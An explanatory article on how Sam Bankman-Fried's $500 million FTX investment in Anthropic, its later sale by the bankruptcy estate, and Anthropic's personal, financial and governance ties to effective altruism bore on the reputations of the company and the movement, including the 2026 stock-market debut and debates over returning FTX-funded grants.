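# How the FTX investment affected the reputations of Anthropic and effective altruism

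## What did FTX buy in Anthropic, and how was the company tied to effective altruism?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in early 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. Its largest early investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, then a crypto billionaire and the best-known donor to effective altruism, a charitable movement to which several of Anthropic's founders also had ties. Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sent him to prison for fraud. Reporters, critics and people inside the movement have argued ever since over how his money affected the reputations of Anthropic and effective altruism. The argument revived when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

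### Bankman-Fried, FTX and effective altruism

Bankman-Fried first worked at Jane Street, a New York trading firm. He then founded Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency, and FTX, an exchange where customers could buy, sell and store it. Alameda spent money that FTX's customers had deposited, much of it on stakes in other companies. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. The run exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customer accounts, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). FTX filed for bankruptcy, and court-supervised managers took over its remaining assets, known as the FTX estate, to sell them and repay customers. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

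Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with their money or careers. Some practise "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income, and Bankman-Fried was the most famous example. The movement's early work dealt largely with global poverty, but many followers came to rank advanced AI among the gravest problems. They reason that a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing, so even a small reduction in its likelihood could do a great deal of good. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) lists this danger among the movement's main concerns and notes that Bankman-Fried backed a number of efforts to reduce it. He also had a grant-making programme, the FTX Future Fund, for long-term risks including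 AI.

Anthropic, which described itself as an AI safety and research company, fitted that interest. Bankman-Fried and Dario Amodei moved in the same circles and both worried about powerful AI. Mutual acquaintances put them in touch shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by Grigera Naón.

### The two funding rounds

Anthropic's first large round, the Series A, came before Bankman-Fried's involvement. Anthropic (2021) announced the $124 million round on 28 May 2021. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led it. The other investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (since renamed Polaris Ventures), according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*.

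The Series B was nearly five times as large as the Series A, at $580 million. Anthropic named "Sam Bankman-Fried, CEO of FTX" as the lead investor. Two of his closest colleagues also invested: Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. Series A investors McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Anthropic did not publish what each investor paid, but Bankman-Fried's companies paid $500 million, which leaves about $80 million from everyone else, including Ellison and Singh.

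The $500 million was 71% of the $704 million Anthropic had raised by then over the two rounds. The company had around 40 employees at the time and said it would spend the new money on large-scale experimental infrastructure, meaning the computing needed to study the safety of big models.

Bankman-Fried bought the Anthropic shares in 2021, but many later writers date the investment to April 2022, when Anthropic announced the funding. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) appeared on 29 April, the day of the announcement. Grigera Naón puts the purchase in late 2021, and Unchained, a crypto news outlet, also gives 2021, adding that Bankman-Fried bought the shares through an FTX subsidiary, Clifton Bay. His $500 million investment must be most of the money announced in 2022, because Anthropic's only other round at the time, the $124 million Series A, was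 too small to include it.

### The stake and its sale

FTX paid $500 million for about 13.5% of Anthropic, according to the *Times* figure that Grigera Naón repeats. That price values the whole company at roughly $3.7 billion. The shares had no voting rights.

By 2024 FTX's stake had shrunk to 7.84%, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). FTX had not sold any shares, but Anthropic had issued new ones to raise billions of dollars from Amazon and other investors, which diluted FTX's stake by making its shares a smaller part of the total. Several reports from 2024, including Unchained's, mistakenly give the diluted figure of about 8% as the share of the company that Bankman-Fried originally bought.

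The estate sold the shares in two batches. In March 2024 it agreed to sell 29.5 million of them, about two-thirds of the holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* gives the main purchasers from the court papers:

- ATIC Third International Investment, of Abu Dhabi, which took 16.6 million shares for $500 million
- Jane Street, which took 3.3 million shares for $100 million
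- funds managed by Fidelity

FTX sold its remaining 15 million shares for $452 million, at $30 each. A repost on Binance dates news of this second sale to the start of June 2024. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale* reports that the biggest buyer was the venture capital fund G Squared, with 4.5 million shares for roughly $135 million, and that more than a dozen hedge funds and investment companies bought the rest.

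Together the two sales brought in about $1.34 billion. FTX had paid an average of a little over $11 each for the 44.5 million shares, so the estate sold them for more than two and a half times the purchase price and made a profit of about $836 million for creditors. The shares would have sold for many times more after Anthropic's stock-market debut.

Two articles in *Fortune* misstate these figures. Grigera Naón writes that Jane Street spent $1.34 billion on the shares, but that is what all the buyers paid together. Her own article also names the Ford Foundation and an investment vehicle linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala as buyers from the estate. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's first employer, spent $100 million in the March sale, about 7.5% of the total, so its purchase of part of his best investment is a much smaller coincidence than the headline suggests. Mathews and Goldman understate the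 price of FTX's whole stake by giving it as $884 million, which was the price of the first batch alone.

### Personal ties to effective altruism

FTX's shareholding ended in 2024. Anthropic's other connections to EA mostly began earlier, and some predate the company by a decade.

Dario Amodei was writing about effective giving while he was a physics graduate student at Princeton. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010), an organisation that researches which charities do the most good per dollar, published his guest post, *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, about how he had picked a charity, a choice he had discussed at length with GiveWell's staff. He wrote that he thought it important to give away a significant portion of his income. He was also an early signatory, the 43rd, of the Giving What We Can Pledge, a public promise to donate at least 10% of one's income to effective charities.

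Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee who was formerly married to William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, was the 67th person to sign the pledge. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* identifies the co-founder Jack Clark as a third signatory. People can sign the pledge without calling themselves effective altruists, so signing is weaker evidence of allegiance than a 2019 blog post by another co-founder, Ben Mann, titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Transformer also reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for a recent EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab.

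Anthropic's closest family connection to EA is through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders associated with EA and now renamed Coefficient Giving. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, as the publication discloses.) In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Karnofsky, then its executive director, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. The couple married later that year. Anthropic did not yet exist, but two of its future founders were already close to the person who directed much of EA's spending.

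Karnofsky, a founder of two major EA institutions, joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, and Mathews and Goldman learned of it after he updated his LinkedIn profile. His title is "member of technical staff", and he went to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's protocols for managing the risks of powerful models, the subject that effective altruists care about most.

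### Financial ties

Even without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic's early shareholders included some of the largest donors to EA causes. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky. Tallinn has long funded research on AI risk. People close to the movement led both of Anthropic's first two funding rounds. They bought shares rather than making grants, so they stood to profit like any other investor.

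Money may also flow from the company to the movement. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and given their history of giving, EA organisations can reasonably hope to receive some of it. Karnofsky has acknowledged a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Commenters on the movement's online forum have argued that expecting large donations from Anthropic shareholders creates a conflict of interest for EA, because it gives the movement a reason to go easy on Anthropic when it criticises AI companies or proposes rules for them.

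### Governance ties

Friendships and shareholdings gave EA organisations no formal say over Anthropic, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust came closer to giving them one. The Trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets it elect some of the company's directors, and eventually most of them. Trustees may not hold a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic introduced the first five trustees in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* in 2023 and said its board had chosen them after a year-long search. Existing trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company. Anthropic had planned such a body before Bankman-Fried invested, writing a forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its Series A documents in 2021.

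| Trustee | Position on joining | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 to present |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023; left by early 2025 |
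| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | 2023; left by early 2025 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | 2025 to present |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Fellow, Brookings Institution; former Federal Reserve chair | July 2026 to present |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist, Harvard University | October 2026 to present |

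All five of the first trustees had some link to EA's institutions. Robinson's was the most direct, because Effective Ventures was the umbrella charity for several of the movement's main organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he later ran. Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell. Bahl's charity, Evidence Action, had long received grants recommended by GiveWell. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy and shared the house with Karnofsky and Amodei. Matheny had started a research centre with tens of millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy.

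Little of that remains. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. The newer trustees came from national security, law, economics and physics. By late October 2026 the Trust consisted of Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Of the four, only Shah has had a career in an EA organisation.

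The directors the Trust elected do not come from the movement either. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan in the Trust's seats on the seven-member board, with a fourth seat vacant. Hastings co-founded Netflix, and the other two also made their careers in large companies.

Meanwhile, the founders' power has grown. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a new class of stock that gives the seven co-founders jointly 50.1% of the vote on most matters other than the election of the Trust's directors. Two of the seven, Dario Amodei and Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can Pledge, and a third, Mann, has called himself an effective altruist in print. Any influence EA ideas still have over how Anthropic is run now depends more on the founders' beliefs than on who sits on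 the Trust.

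## Did Bankman-Fried's money compromise Anthropic?

Critics have raised two main worries about the $500 million. The first is that Bankman-Fried had stolen it, and the second is that it might give FTX power over Anthropic. Prosecutors said he used FTX customers' money to buy stakes in companies, including Anthropic. The evidence for the second worry is much weaker, because his Anthropic shares carried no votes and he had no seat on the board. It is still debatable whether Anthropic should have accepted the money, particularly as Dario Amodei has said he had doubts about Bankman-Fried.

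### Where the money came from

At Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023, prosecutors argued that Alameda had spent FTX customers' deposits on investments, including Anthropic. *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment ever"), published in 2026 by the Chinese business site Huxiu, says Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic through Alameda in October 2021. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had pleaded guilty, testified that he wanted to put another $3 billion into venture investments that autumn. She had warned him that Alameda might not be able to repay its loans if crypto prices fell.

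By the time of Bankman-Fried's trial, Anthropic was worth far more than when he invested, and Amazon had just agreed to invest up to $4 billion in it. Prosecutors expected the defence to argue that the stake's increased value could help repay customers. They asked Judge Lewis Kaplan to exclude its current value from the trial, and he agreed. Fraud is complete once someone takes money by deception, so a later profit is no defence, and hearing about one might have led jurors to think nobody had lost anything. At the sentencing in March 2024, Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence because he can pay it back.

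The trial was about Bankman-Fried's conduct, and prosecutors did not accuse Anthropic of any wrongdoing. Anthropic had also given shares in return for the money, and a bankruptcy estate can recover a gift much more easily than a payment for something of fair value. Bankman-Fried's political donations left the estate with nothing to sell, but its managers sold the Anthropic shares at a profit of $836 million, which went towards repaying creditors.

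The profit does not make the original use of the money acceptable. Customers had not agreed to invest in an AI company, and they bore the risk that it would fail. FTX's repayment plan also valued their crypto at November 2022 prices, so they missed the large rise that followed.

Anthropic spent the $500 million, which was most of its early capital and arrived before the public release of Claude. The company now takes in that much roughly every three days, based on the $17 billion in revenue that Grigera Naón gives for the third quarter of 2026, but its business grew out of research that the early money helped pay for. If prosecutors were right about where the $500 million came from, FTX's customers unknowingly financed a large part of that research.

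### Could FTX have influenced Anthropic?

When FTX collapsed, people in effective altruism did not know what rights its Anthropic shares carried. On the movement's online forum in November 2022, one commenter calculated from a reported $4 billion valuation that investors in the funding round held about 14% of Anthropic. The commenter asked what a buyer of FTX's shares would get, and whether that might include a board seat. Another replied that the answer depended on company documents that were not public, and that the shares might have no votes. The same person expected the FTX estate to struggle to recover anything close to what FTX had paid, but it eventually received more than two and a half times that amount.

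Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, later wrote in an online comment that FTX had bought non-voting shares, after Anthropic was well under way. He was correcting an account that had put Bankman-Fried among the company's first backers. As an early shareholder, Tallinn has a financial interest in Anthropic, but he was also well placed to know the terms.

Amodei said he had seen "enough red flags" to deny Bankman-Fried voting rights and a board seat. The quotation appears on news aggregators, but the original interview has not been found, so the date of the remark is uncertain. If Amodei made it after FTX collapsed, hindsight may have affected his memory of how worried he had been.

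The non-voting terms fit his account, but they are weak evidence that he distrusted Bankman-Fried in particular, because Anthropic has withheld votes from other large investors too. According to its prospectus, Anthropic has a class of non-voting stock, Class N, held mainly by "strategic business partners", and these shares generally become voting shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. That makes the forum's question a sensible one, but FTX held a different class, Series B preferred stock, so the rule does not show what the buyers of FTX's shares received in 2024.

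An investor without votes can still have influence if a company needs more of his money. Anthropic might have wanted to keep Bankman-Fried happy so that he would invest again, but his bankruptcy removed that incentive within about a year of his investment.

### Should Anthropic have taken the money?

Amodei's answer addresses Bankman-Fried's control over Anthropic, but it also raises the question of why, if he saw enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board, he accepted $500 million from him. Withholding voting rights protected Anthropic from an unreliable shareholder, but it didn't protect the company's reputation or the people whose deposits Alameda was spending. Anthropic announced Bankman-Fried as its lead investor in April 2022, which probably helped his standing among people who cared about AI safety.

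Much depends on what the red flags were, and Amodei does not specify them in the quotation. He may have thought Bankman-Fried impulsive or too fond of risk. Many founders would take money from such a person and limit his power, as Anthropic did. It would be far more serious if Amodei had suspected that the money was stolen, but nothing in his remark suggests that he did.

Professional investors had also missed the fraud. Huxiu notes that Sequoia Capital and SoftBank backed FTX, which reached a peak valuation of $32 billion. Their mistake makes Anthropic's easier to understand, but it is not evidence that Anthropic looked into the source of the money.

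It is harder to argue that the company had no alternative. Tallinn has written that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that without backers like him Anthropic would probably have gone to venture capital firms from the start. He thinks the founders did not want investors' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He was discussing the first round, but the same reasoning may explain the second. Bankman-Fried worried about AI risk and could invest a very large sum, so he would have looked like an investor who would let Anthropic put safety first, although the company could not have judged from his views on AI how he had got his money.

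Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime writer on AI risk, said he had declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of the company's plans. Taking an investor's money can also signal approval of the investor. The fair criticism of Anthropic is that it showed poor judgement about whom to associate with, which is a much less serious charge than complicity in fraud.

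### From the collapse to the stock-market debut

Soon after FTX collapsed, criticism of effective altruism (EA) extended beyond the exchange's shares in Anthropic. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, published an essay in *WIRED* at the end of November 2022. She argued that wealthy people associated with EA, including Bankman-Fried, were steering AI research towards ever more powerful systems in the name of saving humanity, and cited Anthropic as an example. Her objection to rich donors setting the direction of a field would have applied even if FTX had been solvent and honest.

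The scandal did not stop large investors from backing Anthropic. In February 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of around 10%. Amazon committed much more in September, a week before jury selection in Bankman-Fried's trial. These deals show that Google and Amazon judged Anthropic a good investment, but they are weak evidence of what the wider public thought of it.

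By 2026, much of the coverage of the stake was about the fortune FTX had missed. Bankman-Fried encouraged this focus. Grigera Naón reports that in a *New York Times* interview published on 16 November, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Bankman-Fried criticised the bankruptcy managers for selling the stake. Huxiu's article is also largely about lost riches, but it calls Amodei a follower of effective altruism and describes the movement as part of the "packaging" that made Bankman-Fried a star.

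Anthropic offered 980 million shares in its initial public offering at $83 each, nearly all of them sold by the company itself (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The first trade on 19 November was at $111.50, but the price fell close to $97 within about half an hour. It ended the day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). US indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

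### What FTX's stake would have been worth

Estimates of how much FTX missed out on vary widely, and the largest, $117.6 billion, is far too high because it ignores dilution after 2024. EconoTimes calculated it in October 2026 by multiplying the 7.84% of Anthropic that FTX owned in 2024 by a possible company value of $1.5 trillion. The article acknowledged that it left out dilution, but the headline gave the figure without that caveat.

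Anthropic kept issuing new shares after 2024, which would have diluted FTX's stake to far less than 7.84% by November 2026.

Multiplying the number of shares by the share price is safer. FTX owned 44,539,240 shares, according to Huxiu, but that number needs adjusting because Anthropic split its stock before the listing. Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026) reports a ten-for-one split on 17 September, which turned each share into ten shares worth a tenth as much.

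The Eastmoney report mentions only Class A and Class N stock, but FTX had owned preferred shares. Preferred shares usually convert to ordinary shares when a company goes public, and their terms normally adjust for any split. Press estimates also make sense only if the split applied to FTX's shares. At $78, the top of Anthropic's first proposed price range, 445 million shares would be worth $34.7 billion, close to the $35 billion in *Fortune*'s headline. Without the split, the figure would be about $3.5 billion.

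The calculation for the first day's close is therefore:

44,539,240 × 10 × $97.17 ≈ $43.3 billion

At the $83 offer price the shares would have been worth about $37 billion, and at the opening price nearly $50 billion.

The same numbers can be used to estimate how far FTX's percentage stake would have shrunk. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the opening price valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares. The earlier totals below are FTX's shares divided by its percentage stake at the time.

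| Date | FTX's shares, adjusted for the split | Approximate total of Anthropic shares | FTX's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, 2021 | 445 million | 3.3 billion | 13.56% |
| Before the estate's sale, 2024 | 445 million | 5.7 billion | 7.84% |
| Stock-market debut, 2026, if FTX had kept them | 445 million | 18 billion | about 2.5% |

Reports of the company's total value differ. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a closing valuation that implies only about 13.4 billion shares. That count probably leaves out shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and others but not yet issued. With that count, FTX's stake would have been about 3.3%. The $43.3 billion figure does not change, because it depends only on the number of FTX's shares and their price.

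The estate received $1.34 billion, about 3% of that sum. Jane Street bought 3.3 million shares for $100 million, and if it had kept them all, they would have been worth about $3.2 billion at the close.

The managers had good reason to sell, though Bankman-Fried's frustration is understandable. Customers had been waiting for their money since November 2022. Keeping the shares would have left part of it in a single private company for about two and a half more years, with no guarantee of success. Kaplan's point at sentencing also counts against Bankman-Fried's complaint, since the bet's later success did not give him the right to make it with other people's money.

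### *The Altruists* and "moral laundering"

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Netflix released *The Altruists*, a drama series about Bankman-Fried and Ellison. It reminded a large audience of the FTX fraud just as Anthropic was in the news for making its founders billionaires. According to an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten, also called *The Altruists* (2026), the series does not explain what happened to FTX's Anthropic shares.

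The coincidence prompted a harsh commentary in *Fortune* on 5 December, *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026). Elizabeth Scharpf, an economist who founded a social enterprise making affordable menstrual pads in Rwanda, treats the listing and the series as two "debuts" for effective altruism. She argues that technology investors took an old idea, put huge sums behind it and used it to excuse reckless ways of getting rich. She credits the idea to development economists such as Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who tested anti-poverty programmes with randomised trials before EA existed and won a Nobel prize for it in 2019.

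Scharpf writes that Bankman-Fried used EA to justify a fraudulent business. She criticizes Anthropic on different grounds and does not mention his $500 million investment in the company. She credits Anthropic with refusing Pentagon demands to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But she points out that its prospectus has more than 90 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and argues that a promise to give away billions does not excuse creating such dangers.

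The length of the warnings is poor evidence of hypocrisy, because US law requires a company selling shares to tell investors about its main risks. The underlying objection, that Anthropic's founders are making a fortune from a technology they consider dangerous, is more serious. Tallinn has called a similar complaint about his own AI investments fair, although he thinks Anthropic would have found the money without him. Scharpf places Anthropic beside Bankman-Fried and makes his fraud part of the case against the company, but the objection would stand even if Bankman-Fried had never invested.

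## Should AI-safety organisations have taken crypto money?

Bankman-Fried also gave money to groups working on AI safety. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, for causes that included AI, pandemics and effective altruism (EA). After FTX collapsed, the recipients had to decide whether to return money that might have come from FTX's customers. EA leaders also faced an early version of Scharpf's complaint that the movement's ideas had given Bankman-Fried an excuse.

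### Did effective altruism excuse the fraud?

One of the harshest criticisms came from Dustin Moskovitz, a major EA donor who had invested in Anthropic's first funding round. He wrote on Twitter that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or supplied a "convenient rationalization" for it. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported the tweet alongside the more general criticism that EA lets good ends justify bad means. Someone who judges actions only by their results might conclude that theft is acceptable if the money saves enough lives. Bankman-Fried had often told journalists that earning to give was his only reason for going into finance.

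William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded EA and had been an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, replied on 11 November 2022 in a Twitter thread, which he reposted on the movement's forum as *A personal statement on FTX* (MacAskill, 2022). He wrote that if FTX's leaders had misused customers' money, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He cited earlier warnings against ends-justify-the-means reasoning, including his own and Holden Karnofsky's. He admitted that some of the goodwill towards FTX came from ideas he had spent his career promoting, and said he would be ashamed if that goodwill had "laundered fraud".

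Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who later joined Anthropic, had posted a more philosophical answer, *We must be very clear* (evhub, 2022), the day before. He described himself as about as committed to utilitarianism as anyone could be, but still called fraud for EA's benefit "basically unacceptable". He argued that people easily persuade themselves that what gives them money or power is good for everyone, so anyone who thinks a fraud is justified should distrust their own reasoning. He also argued that a firm commitment never to cheat makes other people willing to cooperate. He expected the damage from FTX to outweigh the good its grants had done.

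A commenter objected that the benefits of such a commitment could not be infinite, and that "a few billion is quite a lot". Others replied that nobody can be sure enough of not getting caught to justify the risk. That reply fits FTX, where the fraud destroyed far more than Bankman-Fried gave away, but it makes honesty depend on the odds of getting caught. MacAskill's appeal to ordinary moral limits is a stronger reply to the charge, although Kahn noted that some of the passages MacAskill cited also warned that bad publicity would hurt the cause.

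The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, the day of Hubinger's post (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). The five signatories of the resignation letter, including Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill, said they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund (The Block, *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*). They expected many promised grants to go unpaid.

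Some readers of Hubinger's post thought public condemnation was too easy, since FTX could no longer fund anyone. As a harder test, one asked whether EA organisations would refuse Bankman-Fried's money if he made a few billion dollars some other way.

### What EA leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried

Several of the movement's leaders had heard serious complaints about Bankman-Fried years before the collapse. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) appeared within days of the bankruptcy, and TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* gave a much fuller account in March 2023.

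Alameda began as an EA project. Bankman-Fried launched it in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and they planned to donate half the profits. Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's first funding round, lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether.

In April 2018 Mac Aulay and three other executives tried to remove Bankman-Fried. In their planning document, they accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused to go, so the four resigned, along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees.

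According to TIME's sources, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund. At least three people warned MacAskill. One of the movement's leaders complained in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor", and a former Alameda engineer, Naia Bouscal, recalled that he "basically took Sam's side". Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019. Three years later, MacAskill replied "Very much so!" when Elon Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

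None of the people who raised concerns had reported a specific crime, and none foresaw a fraud on this scale. Prosecutors said the fraud began in 2019. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions for the article, citing an ongoing investigation. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, did not respond.

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, published in April 2024, MacAskill wrote that former Alameda staff had described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, bad at handling conflict and inclined to double down, and had expected the firm to fail (MacAskill, 2024). When Alameda and FTX thrived and leading investors backed them, he concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Some of the critics seemed to agree, because they had gone on to advise the Future Fund, take its grants or trade on FTX. MacAskill said lawyers had advised him against speaking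 sooner.

Readers objected to this account because the complaints MacAskill listed were mostly about competence, while TIME's sources said they had warned him about dishonesty. Readers also pointed out that critics who returned to FTX had a financial reason to do so, which makes their return poor evidence that they trusted Bankman-Fried. Another commenter had estimated in November 2021 that FTX's customers had a 10% chance each year of losing their money, and had recommended keeping FTX out of the Future Fund's name. That commenter was worried about hacks and bad investments and did not predict fraud.

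Effective Ventures, EA's umbrella charity, had hired the law firm Mintz to run the investigation that MacAskill and Beckstead cited, which ended in September 2023. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud, according to the charity's *EV updates*, a December 2023 statement by Zach Robinson, who was also an Anthropic trustee at the time. Effective Ventures did not publish the full findings, and Robinson accepted that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. There is no evidence that the leaders knew Bankman-Fried was stealing. Without a fuller account of who heard what, the case against them is that they trusted and promoted him although his colleagues had called him a liar.

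### What recipients did with the money

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. Ought, which built AI tools to help people reason, received $5 million, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, received $1.25 million. FTX's Future Fund also let people outside it make grants with little supervision, and some of that money went to independent AI safety researchers.

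Much larger sums went to organisations that promoted EA or raised money for its causes. TIME counted $33 million, about a fifth of what the fund awarded, for three groups connected to MacAskill: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fundraising group Longview Philanthropy and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

| Recipient | Money from FTX sources | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures (UK and US) | $26.8 million in 2022 | Paid the estate an equal sum in settlements |
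| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | Estate sought a subpoena in October 2023 |
| Stanford University | About $5.5 million | Said in September 2023 that it would return the gifts |
| ProPublica | $1.6 million of a planned $5 million | Agreed with the estate in November 2023 to return it |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Returned it in November 2023, less costs |
| Our World in Data | None; the fund offered $7.5 million | Trustees refused the offer |

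ARC decided within days of the collapse to return its FTX grant. In *Funding from FTX* (ARC, 2022), it stated that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the grant aside until it could return it responsibly. ARC called the decision "particularly straightforward" because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.25 million that month, so returning the FTX grant probably did little harm to its research.

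The estate took a more formal approach to the Center for AI Safety. In October 2023 it asked a Delaware bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena the group for information about the payments and any contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The request was part of a wider search for assets that had left FTX before the bankruptcy. Such a demand for records does not imply that the recipient knew of the fraud.

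Effective Ventures' settlement was by far the largest of these repayments. Its British and American charities paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid about $4.25 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), so the American one paid about $22.5 million. A commenter who read the court filing noted that the charities kept the money FTX gave them in 2018 and 2019, about a tenth of the total.

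The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, found that the British trustees had acted quickly to protect the funds after the collapse, but it was more critical of how the charity had run itself before then. Two trustees also held roles in FTX's charitable operations, which made it unclear at times whom they were acting for, and the charity did not require trustees to declare such conflicts until October 2022. The regulator found no evidence that these conflicts had led anyone to act against the charity's interests.

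Recipients outside EA also gave money back. ProPublica (2022), a non-profit news organisation, announced in December 2022 that it would return its grant. Stanford, where both of Bankman-Fried's parents had taught law, told Fortune (2023) through a spokesperson that the gifts it had received were largely for pandemic-related research.

### Did recipients have to return it?

US bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim gifts that an insolvent company made in the years before it failed, even from recipients who accepted them in good faith. But one commenter on Effective Ventures' statement pointed out that FTX's lawyers charged around $2,000 an hour, and that many of the other claims were too small to justify much litigation.

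A small grant was therefore fairly safe in practice, but the moral argument for returning it did not depend on its size. If Bankman-Fried took the money from customers, they still had a claim to it after he gave it to a good cause. An outsider on the movement's forum accused recipients of asking only whether the law could force them to pay, and argued that keeping the money amounted to endorsing the fraud.

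The best-known argument for keeping the money came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. On 12 November 2022, he wrote that people who had done the work a grant paid for, or were still going to do it, had no moral duty to return the money. Those who could no longer do the work might return part of it once they knew it would reach customers, but should keep enough to live on while they looked for another job. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, a later opposing forum post, accepted that compassion for blameless recipients had motivated his advice.

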